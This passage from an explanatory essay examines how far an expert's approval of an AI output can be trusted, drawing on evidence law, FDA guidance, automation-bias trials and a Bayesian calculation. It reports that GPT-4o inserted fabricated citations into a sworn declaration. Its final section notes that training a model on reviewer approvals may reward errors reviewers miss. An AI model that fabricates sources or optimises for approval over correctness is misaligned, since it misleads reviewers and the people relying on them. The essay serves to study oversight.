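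| Is the method reliable? | Can she state how she checked, and could that check have exposed an error? |
| What is its error rate? | How often do reviewers who check in this way miss errors? |
| Did the expert apply it reliably here? | Did she carry out that check on this output? |

The pharmacist in the enoxaparin case does well on three of the five. She is in the right field, she could state her checks in a sentence, and she made them on the output in front of her. She does less well on the other two, because her only facts were the values the doctor had typed and her error rate is unknown.

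A reviewer with experience in a related field may still lack the specific expertise needed to judge an AI output. In *State v. Puloka*, a Washington murder case decided in 2024, the defence offered a phone video that a video producer had sharpened with AI software. The producer had no training in forensic video analysis and did not know what the software's developers had trained it on. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court excluded the video, partly because the software showed what its model predicted "should be shown" rather than what had happened. An experienced user of an AI tool is often in the same position, as is a good general physician who approves an AI system's reading of a rare scan.

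Asking about the reviewer's method separates sign-offs that otherwise look alike. A reviewer who says "I recalculated the clearance and looked up the dosing rule" has described a procedure that somebody else could repeat, or try on answers with known mistakes. Nobody can test whether "I read it carefully and it seemed right" finds errors, because it describes a state of mind. *Kumho Tire* suggests also comparing the review with what the reviewer does when no AI is involved. If hospital pharmacists normally open the chart before they approve a doctor's order for a blood thinner, a pharmacist who skips the chart because an AI system wrote the answer is working below her profession's standard.

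The last row of the table is meant to detect approvals clicked after four seconds. A hospital may have an excellent written procedure for reviewing doses, with a measured error rate, but it learns nothing about tonight's dose if the pharmacist did not follow that procedure. Rule 702(d) exists for the same reason. A good laboratory method does not help if the technician mislabels the tube.

In court, the party who wants the jury to hear the expert has to show all this, whereas a reviewer's sign-off usually counts until somebody finds a reason to doubt it. An organisation that wants outsiders to rely on its reviewers could take on the same burden by publishing its answers. That would be easy for the first and third questions but would take real work for the fourth.

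### What passing the test does not establish

The comparison with courts is limited in an important way, because a judge who admits an expert decides only that the jury may hear the opinion. Experts for both sides can pass the test and contradict each other, just as opposing lawyers can sign conflicting filings. The "more likely than not" standard applies to requirements such as the reliability of the expert's method, not to the truth of the conclusion. An opinion that a judge excludes may still be correct.

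Once a court admits an expert's opinion, the other side can attack it. The Supreme Court wrote in *Daubert* that cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions to the jury are the proper means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence". A sign-off seldom faces such a challenge. The nurse reads "Approved" and gives the injection, and nobody asks the pharmacist whether she opened the chart. So a reviewer who could satisfy Rule 702 has shown that her opinion deserves attention, but the reader still has to decide how far to believe it.

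Reviewers are also less likely than expert witnesses to be chosen for the conclusion they will reach. Litigants choose experts who will support their case, which is the source of bias that most worries courts and part of the reason judges screen experts. A hospital does not normally pick a pharmacist because she is likely to approve 70 mg, though she may have other motives for approving it.

### Experts who pass on someone else's conclusion

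No expert checks everything personally. A doctor who testifies about a patient relies on laboratory results, X-rays and nurses' notes. Rule 703 lets experts base opinions on facts that the jury could not hear directly, as long as experts in the field would reasonably rely on facts of that kind. The rule limits how much of this material the expert may repeat to the jury, because otherwise a party could bring in any statement it liked by using an expert as a conduit, someone who merely repeats it.

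Someone who reviews AI outputs is in a similar position to the expert witness in *Dura Automotive v. CTS* (2002), a case decided by the federal appeals court in Chicago. The witness, a groundwater specialist, gave an opinion about which factories had polluted a town's wells. His opinion depended on computer models that colleagues at his firm had built and run, and he admitted he was not an expert in such models. The court accepted that experts may use assistants, even for important work, and need not call them all as witnesses. But it upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude him, because these assistants had exercised professional judgement that he was not competent to assess, and an expert may not be "the mouthpiece of a scientist in a different specialty".

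In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the substitute witness was in the right specialty but had taken no part in the tests he testified about. Another analyst at a state laboratory had tested substances found with Jason Smith, who was charged with drug offences, but she had left the laboratory before his trial. The substitute, called by the prosecution, read her notes and report, told the jury what she had done, and gave an "independent opinion" that the substances were illegal drugs. The Supreme Court reasoned that her statements supported his opinion only if they were true, so the prosecution had relied on their truth although Smith could not question her. The Court sent the case back to Arizona to decide whether her notes were "testimonial", roughly meaning that she wrote them for use in a prosecution, since the constitutional right to confront witnesses covers only statements of that kind.

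Courts have since disagreed about how far the decision goes. It plainly restricts an expert who repeats an absent analyst's findings to the jury. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reports that most lower courts seem to think it also stops the expert from relying on those findings without repeating them. The committee expects the Supreme Court to settle the question and has put off any change to Rule 703.

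The reasoning in *Smith* applies equally to AI systems, because it concerns how one opinion supports another. If a reviewer's approval is worth something only if the AI system was right, it can't be a reason to think that the system was right. The legal rules themselves don't apply directly to AI systems. The right of confrontation belongs to criminal defendants and concerns human witnesses, and the committee thinks the rule against hearsay probably doesn't apply to an AI output either.

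Suppose the output had recommended 55 mg of enoxaparin once a day, with the explanation that the system had adjusted the dose by comparing the patient with 40,000 similar ones. The pharmacist can confirm that 55 mg is not an absurd dose and that the patient has no allergy to heparin, but she cannot derive 55 mg from his age, weight and creatinine. If she enters "Approved" anyway, she is passing on the dose without having verified it, however carefully she checked the allergy. She could instead reject the output, or sign for the allergy check alone and record that she did not verify the dose.

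To reconstruct the system's answer, a reviewer needs a way to reach the conclusion that does not rely on the output, such as the original pharmacist's own calculation of 70 mg. The reviewer does not have to retrace the system's own steps, which nobody could do for a large language model.

An obvious difficulty for the strict view is that the pharmacist also accepted the creatinine result without repeating the blood test. Rule 703 suggests why this was reasonable. Pharmacists rely on hospital laboratories because the laboratories calibrate their machines, run samples with known values and investigate discrepancies. Pharmacists could reasonably rely on an AI system with a comparable record, but the reader's confidence in the dose would then have to come from that record and not from the pharmacist's sign-off.

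### When the expert cannot answer for the AI

Judges have begun to hear testimony from experts who used AI. *Matter of Weber* (2024), in a New York court that handles estates and trusts, concerned a trustee who had kept a property in the Bahamas. A beneficiary's expert calculated what the family would have earned by selling it and investing the money, and cross-checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. On the witness stand, he could not remember what he had asked Copilot, say which sources it had used, or explain how it worked. He insisted that his profession generally accepted such tools but could not name a publication to support this.

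The judge then tried Copilot on a simpler version of the problem, asking what $250,000 invested in a particular fund in 2004 would have been worth in 2021. On three court computers, Copilot gave answers of about $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000. The judge thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability. That seems a little harsh, since the answers differ by only about 0.3%. The expert's missing records were a more serious problem, because without the question the expert had asked, nobody could repeat his cross-check or tell whether it had tested the right thing. The judge had other reasons for rejecting the damages claim, so the outcome did not depend on Copilot. But the judge also ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should be subject to a *Frye* hearing.

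*Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) was a challenge to a Minnesota law against deepfakes in election campaigns. The state's attorney general submitted a sworn declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and deception. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting and that it had apparently inserted citations where he had meant to add references later. He stood by every substantive point. The judge accepted his explanation and did not object to experts using AI for research. But she excluded the declaration because the false citations had destroyed his credibility with the court, and she refused to let the state file a corrected version.

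That may have been unfair to the evidence. If the errors arose only where Hancock had left gaps for references, they suggest little about the arguments he wrote himself, and no one had shown those to be wrong. But he could have found the false references in minutes, and he signed the document under penalty of perjury. Readers of a sworn declaration cannot watch the expert work, so they have to infer how carefully he checked the rest from the parts they can verify. A reviewer who approves an output containing an invented source gives her readers the same reason to doubt her other checks.

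An English family judge took a milder course than exclusion in *Cornwall Council v M* (2026). Jacqueline So's *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (2026) describes how an independent social worker, acting as an expert, used Copilot in assessments of the parents and of relatives who might take in the children, and in a later addendum. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the evidence and could not give it much weight. Reducing the weight suits sign-offs better than exclusion does, because few readers of a sign-off have to accept or reject it outright. They can become slightly more confident in the answer, or check it themselves.

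### AI evidence with no expert at all

In each of these cases, the other side could at least question a person about the AI. It is unclear how Rule 702 applies when no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee's example is a face-recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button" but does not know how the system works. The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert, and the same conclusion would be expert opinion if a witness gave it, the evidence would have to satisfy Rule 702(a) to (d). The draft exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales.

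According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice against, and the public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* quotes the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, as saying, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved".

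The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that "machine-generated" was so broad that parties might have to prove the reliability of phone-location data and security footage, which courts routinely admit. The Washington Legal Foundation, by contrast, argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, presumably because it would give them an official way to do without an expert. Other critics pointed to the cost of hiring specialists to analyse complex systems, which wealthy litigants could more easily afford. In the hearing papers published by U.S. Courts, one commenter complained that the draft would force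 readers to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms.

People also disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. The Department of Justice told the committee that AI evidence offered without an expert was still hypothetical, and that judges could already deal with it. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing it. She distinguished tools that only copy the contents of a phone from tools that do an expert's work by analysing the copy to find patterns or infer relationships. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, pointed out that under the present rules a judge could admit the results of such an analysis through a lay witness without any test of their reliability.

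The committee redrafted the rule in response. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general and requires advance notice to the other side. Its main change is that a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. According to the draft's explanatory note, a court should usually find that a system whose results nobody can explain has not been shown to be reliable, but an expert may overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

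This gives two grounds for relying on an answer. Someone can follow the reasons for it, or someone can show that the process behind it rarely fails. A reviewer who can't follow the reasons doesn't do much to fill in for evidence that the process is reliable, because her approval doesn't measure the system's error rate. The note also lists what a judge should ask when relying on the second ground: whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it. A hospital that wants its pharmacists to accept doses they can't reconstruct could start with those questions.

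On 7 May 2026, the committee decided to consult specialists before publishing the new draft for another round of comments. The Standing Committee, which supervises it, took no action on the rule when it met on 3–4 June. Lexvisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026) gives 15 October 2026 as the date set for a small conference of technical experts and practising lawyers. Before the conference, the lawyers' group LCJ urged the committee, in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, to consider whether AI evidence that passes the reliability test "can be meaningfully tested at trial" when there is no expert to question.

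Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, AI output must meet Rule 702 when an expert presents it in federal court, but may face a lower standard when no expert is involved.

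The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead close the gap through hearsay law, which generally excludes statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. No rule squarely forbids this testimony, and the federal definition of hearsay currently covers only statements by a person. If courts treated ChatGPT's conclusion like a stranger's, the officer could not repeat it to the jury.

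The Advisory Committee thought hearsay rules were a poor fit because the usual cure for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But courts normally treat the inability to question a human speaker as a reason to exclude the statement, so the committee's point could support Bellin's position. A drawback of the hearsay approach is that it depends on whether a statement was made outside the courtroom, not on how accurate its source is, so without suitable exceptions it could exclude well-validated systems along with bad ones. Under Rule 703, an expert could also still rely on the output if others in the field would reasonably do so, and the judge would have to decide whether the expert had formed her own opinion or was only repeating the output.

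### What experts should disclose

All these tests depend on someone knowing that the expert used AI. In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, recommended that experts declare when AI has generated or influenced the substance of their reports. The aim is "to enable the expert's evidence to be scrutinised and tested effectively" (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped lead the work, expects a declaration to cover the method the expert used and why AI was suitable for the purpose, but to name the tool only in exceptional cases. She told a conference of expert witnesses that the key risk was "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent".

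The council did not ask the same of lawyers. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that it rejected any general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in the arguments they file, because they are already professionally responsible for those documents. The difference makes sense because a judge can check a lawyer's reasoning against the law, so it may be enough to know who is responsible for it. An expert's opinion is itself evidence, and its value depends on how the expert formed it. Most sign-offs on AI outputs are like expert reports in this respect, but many record only a name, which the council thought was enough for lawyers.

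Deciding which uses of AI experts should disclose is harder. The council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), exempted transcription and spell checking, which seems uncontroversial. According to Mondaq's *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI*, the council's original consultation also found it difficult to see why experts should disclose using AI as a research tool or to extract material from long documents. *Kohls* suggests a reason for disclosure, because Hancock's trouble began with references. The final wording emphasizes whether AI influenced the substance, so it would probably cover an article that an expert cites to support an opinion, though an expert who thinks of references as formatting might disagree.

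Since December 2024, Ontario's civil procedure rules have required experts to certify that they are satisfied that the authorities and other documents cited in their reports are authentic, with some exceptions. An expert can comply without mentioning AI. Because the certificate commits the expert to a specific check, it is more informative about the authenticity of those sources than a general statement that the expert used AI responsibly.

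### The FDA's test for clinical software

US medical regulation applies a similar check to the software instead of the reviewer. The law exempts software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information of the kind that clinicians normally use, and it must support or advise a health professional, not a patient. Fourth, it must be meant to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation.

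The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. For the fourth, it recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it uses and how well it has performed in validation. The software should also show the professional the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing or look wrong. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because a professional with no time to review the basis for a recommendation will tend to accept it.

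The enoxaparin answer seems to come close to this standard. It showed the clearance, the dosing rule and the source, and a pharmacist could check all of them in four minutes. It would have come closer if the screen had also shown that nobody had supplied earlier creatinine results. The answer of 55 mg, derived from 40,000 unnamed patients, would have trouble meeting the standard, because a description of the method would not let her tell whether the number was right for this patient.

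The legal test concerns what the software is intended to make possible. A developer can meet it by clearly displaying the basis of every recommendation, even if the clinicians at a particular hospital never look. A patient can therefore infer from a product's exemption that a reviewer could have checked the answer, but she can learn whether the reviewer did so only from the hospital's own records.

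## How often expert reviewers miss errors, and how much one approval adds

The pharmacist in the enoxaparin case has no measured error rate, and neither do most people who sign off AI outputs. Researchers measure such rates by planting errors in some outputs and showing the whole set to experts. The experts' catch rate is the share of altered outputs that they reject, and their *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Both matter, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but doesn't help anyone tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

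Much of this work comes from medicine, and most of it concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against other evidence or one's own judgement.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

The clearest early measurement comes from a mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, though it did not involve a language model. According to Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, each shown with a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly,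 the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

The product was fictitious, it "erred" far more often than systems in clinical use do, and no patient depended on the result. Sánchez therefore takes the experiment as proof that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not as an estimate of how often it misleads them at work. Radiologists who are responsible for a real patient and have time to look again might do better. In another experiment in the same review, identical wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

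A system can also mislead by leaving something out. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many errors. It still matters for sign-offs because an omission gives the reviewer nothing to disagree with, as when the pharmacist had a dose to check but her screen didn't mention a lumbar puncture.

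*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of advice from a language model. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, use ordinary reference works, or both. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group was which. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis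 was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with error-free advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice.

Those averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the sound cases, its whole loss came from the flawed ones, where its first-choice diagnosis would have been right only about 62% of the time. That is a large drop, but the doctors would still usually have reached the right diagnosis despite the advice. The 62% is not quite the rate at which doctors caught bad advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and those who never read the advice could not have caught its errors. The results are also little help in judging the course, since everyone had taken it. The doctors had about twelve minutes per case and no patient to examine,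 so the trial does not show how they would do with an hour and a full chart.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw two warnings. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The other gave an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, with a red, amber or green light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval was 1.4 to 13.9, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice as large.

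Qazi and colleagues tested both warnings together, so their result doesn't show that a reminder alone makes doctors more careful. The traffic light also showed the doctors which recommendations to distrust. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the three models that rated the advice, and not from the doctors' own vigilance. This hardly matters to a patient, but it matters to someone trying to work out what the doctor's approval adds, because a doctor who follows the light is passing on the models' rating.

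The format of a system's answer can affect how often reviewers catch errors as much as a warning does. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases each, from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same wrong answer in 25–31% of cases, and those who saw the reasoning did so in 30%. Among those who saw the ranked list, 63–80% gave the wrong diagnosis that was listed first.

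The last result is surprising because a ranked list resembles good medical practice. The comparison is imperfect, since GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format and some radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis without help. Still, it is a reason not to quote a single catch rate for radiologists. The step-by-step group also had the best overall accuracy, 12.2 percentage points above the radiologists who worked alone. None of these radiologists could ask for an earlier scan or phone the referring doctor, as they could at work.

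Clinicians also deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view, and explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The pharmacist read the output first. Her own checks gave her some protection, but on any point that she only read and found plausible, she was in the same position as those clinicians. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites earlier research which found that people defer more to an output the harder it is to verify. Reviewers are therefore most likely to defer on the outputs for which an organisation would most want an expert's opinion.

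### A study that measured both rates

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured the catch rate and the false-alarm rate of the same experts. EduPanel is an AI system that watches a teaching video and scores it from 1 to 5 for a particular kind of learner on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. In a second round they saw the system's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The instructions warned them that "the assistant can be wrong" but did not mention that the researchers had moved some of the scores by at least two points. After the researchers discarded doubtful cases, 26 planted errors remained, all of which an expert could detect from the video itself.

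The experts marked disagreement with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the errors of two points, 41% of those of three points and 55% of those of four. Four points is the largest error that a five-point scale allows, so the experts failed to object to nearly half of the worst scores the system could have given. (An expert who chose the neutral middle of the agreement scale counted as having missed the error.)

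The experts seldom changed their own scores, doing so in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. That reading needs some care, because an expert who had already given a video a 4, saw the AI give it a 1 and kept the 4 had done nothing wrong. But the result does show that experts can express disagreement on a form without changing the final record, so a hospital that counted only changes would find a lower catch rate than one that counted every expressed doubt.

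One unplanted error is a better example of failing to act. A biology video placed DNA copying in the wrong stage of cell division. EduPanel identified the error, but all twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round. One expert scored it despite commenting that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

These figures may not apply to other reviewers. The experts were judging the quality of teaching, and they often disagreed about it even before they saw the AI's scores. A pharmacist who compares a dose with a published table has a much firmer standard, and I would expect her to catch more than 44% of wrong doses. But the experts had also formed their own opinions first, which should have helped them. The study had no group with extra time or reference materials, so it doesn't show whether either would have raised the 44%.

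### More time and better tools

Extra time helps only if reviewers spend it looking for reasons why the output might be wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants made a first guess, read an answer from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Its accuracy was 75%.

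After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This happened even in the second wave, when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any one of the AI's claims made people more confident in its conclusion. Participants answered 74% of the questions correctly, and a second group, who also received a list of points to research from the same AI system, answered 73% correctly. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting every AI answer without reading it. Ten other people who never saw the AI's answers also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study.

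The participants were not experts in the subjects, whereas an experienced surgeon would know which claim in an answer about surgery to doubt first. The experiment is a reason not to assume that a review was good because it was long, but it does not show that specialists waste their extra time.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people discussed four questions each with a chatbot. Those who first read arguments for both possible answers did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, though not overall. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that showing reviewers the best case against an output alongside it could be an easy way to help them catch errors.

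Other tools look for errors directly. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. The systems tended to find different errors, so together they found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI research. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In a separate set of 60 papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, of which human researchers confirmed 263, or 83%.

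A reviewer with a list like that would presumably catch more than she does alone, but neither study measured this. Litvak also did not count false alarms, so a reviewer might spend much of her time dismissing flags on good sentences. She might also be less careful with anything the tool didn't flag, as the breast-screening readers were.

The best evidence that experts do well with AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each image. Their reading workload fell by 44%, and cancers found between screening rounds were no more common. The trial measured only the combined result, so it doesn't show how often the radiologists corrected the AI. But it was far larger and more realistic than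 any of the experiments with planted errors, and it is evidence against the conclusion that experts and AI systems simply make each other worse.

### Answers that experts themselves dispute

Researchers know where the errors are when they plant them. To find naturally occurring errors, they usually compare each output with a reference answer, which can itself be flawed.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physics doctoral students re-examined 250 questions, from four sets of test problems, on which GPT-5.6-Sol's answer had been marked wrong. They decided whether each case was due to a model error, a grader rejecting a correct answer, or a defect in the question or reference answer. They attributed only 12 of the 250 to model error. One grading program had given no credit to an answer that differed from the reference only in how it wrote a fraction.

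Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and chose different explanations for 56 (29%). In 34 of those cases, they agreed that the model was not at fault but disagreed about whether the question or the grader was. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model had made a mistake. If each question has one correct explanation, at least one student was wrong in every disagreement, so at least 56 of the 392 explanations they chose, about 14%, were wrong. The true share could be higher because both students could have made the same mistake, especially since they had read the same AI-written preliminary review.

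The 29% comes from answers that a grader had already marked wrong, so it does not apply to AI answers in general. Such a collection is bound to contain many ambiguous questions and unusual notations. Reviewers would probably agree more often on a random sample, and senior physicists who spent a day on each problem might agree more often even on these answers. But the result undermines the idea that an expert can always tell whether an answer is right by reading it, and it should make readers cautious about published accuracy figures. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of hard test questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's measured accuracy rose from 47% to 79% after experts removed the defective questions and corrected the grading.

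### What one approval adds

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 800 are right. A reviewer with the rates measured in EduPanel rejects 80 of the 800 right ones and 88 of the 200 wrong ones. She approves the other 832, of which 720 are right. A reader who knows only that she approved an output should be about 87% confident that it is right, compared with 80% before her review.

In general, let p be the *prior accuracy*, the probability that an output of this kind is correct before anyone reviews it. Let s be the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

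P(correct | approved) = p(1 − f) ÷ [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

The numerator is the share of all outputs that are right and approved. The denominator adds the share that are wrong and approved.

Equivalently, approval multiplies the odds that the output is right by (1 − f) ÷ (1 − s), the factor used in Goldman's test for a non-discriminating reflector. With EduPanel's rates, this factor is 0.90 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.6, so odds of 4 to 1 (80%) become about 6.4 to 1. If the reviewer caught 90% of errors with the same false-alarm rate, the factor would be 9, and approval would raise the probability that the output is right from 80% to about 97%.

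| Prior accuracy | After approval, catch rate 44% | After approval, catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 32% |
| 50% | 62% | 90% |
| 80% | 87% | 97% |
| 95% | 97% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

(The false-alarm rate is 10% throughout. The catch rate of 44% comes from judgements of teaching videos and serves here only as an illustration.)

In the top row, the system gets the question right 5% of the time, and an answer that an expert has approved is right about 8% of the time. Approval adds so little because there are 19 wrong answers for every right one, and a typical expert approves more than half of the wrong ones. Even an answer approved by the much better reviewer in the last column is probably wrong.

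It follows that a reader who wants to know how far to trust an approved output often needs the prior accuracy more than anything about the reviewer. The physics results show how easily that number can mislead. Someone who took GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy on the exam questions to be 47% would put an approved answer at 59%, using EduPanel's rates. With the corrected figure of 79% the same approval leads to 86%. (The corrected figure covers only the questions that survived the experts' review, so it may not fit a physicist's less tidy questions.)

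The formula doesn't cover the outputs that the reviewer rejects, and when a system is very accurate, most of her rejections will be mistakes. At a prior accuracy of 99% and EduPanel's rates, about 96% of the outputs she rejects are correct. Suppose she replaces every rejected output with her own answer, and her answers are right 80% of the time. The outputs she approved are 99.4% right, but the full set, including her replacements, is only 97.4% right, which is worse than the 99% without review.

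Something like this seems to happen in practice. Medical Economics describes research in which adding a person to check an AI's work significantly lowered performance when the AI alone outperformed people. It attributes this partly to people's tendency to override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on diagnostic reasoning, while doctors who could consult it scored 76% and doctors who could not scored 74%. An approval can therefore be evidence that an output is right even if the review process as a whole does harm.

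Three further problems concern the formula's inputs. The formula treats prior accuracy and catch rate as fixed and separate, but in practice each can change the other.

### Rare errors

Errors were common in all the planted-error experiments described so far. In the 2025 trial, half the recommendations that the affected doctors received were wrong, as were 12 of the 40 test suggestions in the mammography study. Many working systems err much less often. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites earlier research that found people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of those errors. A catch rate measured in a laboratory where half the answers are wrong will therefore be too high for a ward where one in a hundred is wrong.

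If the pharmacist reviews 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, at EduPanel's rates, she will object to 44 wrong outputs and 990 right ones. After a few weeks of hearing from doctors that her objections were unfounded, she will probably object less, and she has no way to drop only the unfounded objections. If her catch rate falls to 22%, 78 wrong outputs will get through instead of 56.

Time pressure has the same effect. A study cited by Naito found that when a promotion cuts the time patent examiners get for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. An organisation whose AI system has improved may well decide that each output needs less review time. The improvement raises p but the shorter review lowers s, so the approved outputs may be more accurate than before even though the approvals add almost nothing.

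Better systems may also make errors that are harder to spot. In EduPanel, experts caught only 29% of the smallest planted errors. Developers seem likely to remove obvious mistakes first, though none of these experiments tested this. If they do, reviewers would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors even if they stayed just as careful.

### Retrying until somebody approves

When a reviewer rejects an answer, it often makes sense for the user to ask the system again. On the corrected physics exam questions, GPT-5.6-Sol was right in 79% of single attempts, but at least one of four attempts was right on 91% of the questions. The extra attempts help only if someone recognises which one is right.

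On the question that the system gets right 5% of the time, a reviewer with EduPanel's rates approves about 58% of the answers. If the attempts are independent, there is a 92% chance that she will approve at least one of the first three. An approved answer still has only an 8% chance of being right, however many attempts it took to get one.

The damage appears when readers look at approved answers as a group. For example, a system might face 500 easy questions, which it gets right 95% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it gets right 5% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 80%. If the reviewer sees one answer to each question, she approves 499 answers, and about 87% of them are right, as the formula predicts. She leaves 42 of the hard questions without an approved answer, which is a useful signal that something is wrong. If users instead retry until she approves, all 600 questions end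 up with an approved answer, but only 82% of those answers are right. Of the 100 approved answers to hard questions, about 92 are wrong.

The final record shows which of the two procedures was used only if it includes the rejected attempts. The calculation also overstates the reviewer's reliability by treating her as equally alert on the first and fourth versions of an answer. The user may also have reworded the request to address her objection, so the new answer may differ from the old one mainly in the part she objected to.

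### Training a model on approvals

Approvals are useful data, and a developer may want to train the next version of the system to produce outputs that reviewers approve. But an error that reviewers miss earns the same reward as a correct answer, so this training discourages only the mistakes they notice and may even encourage the rest.

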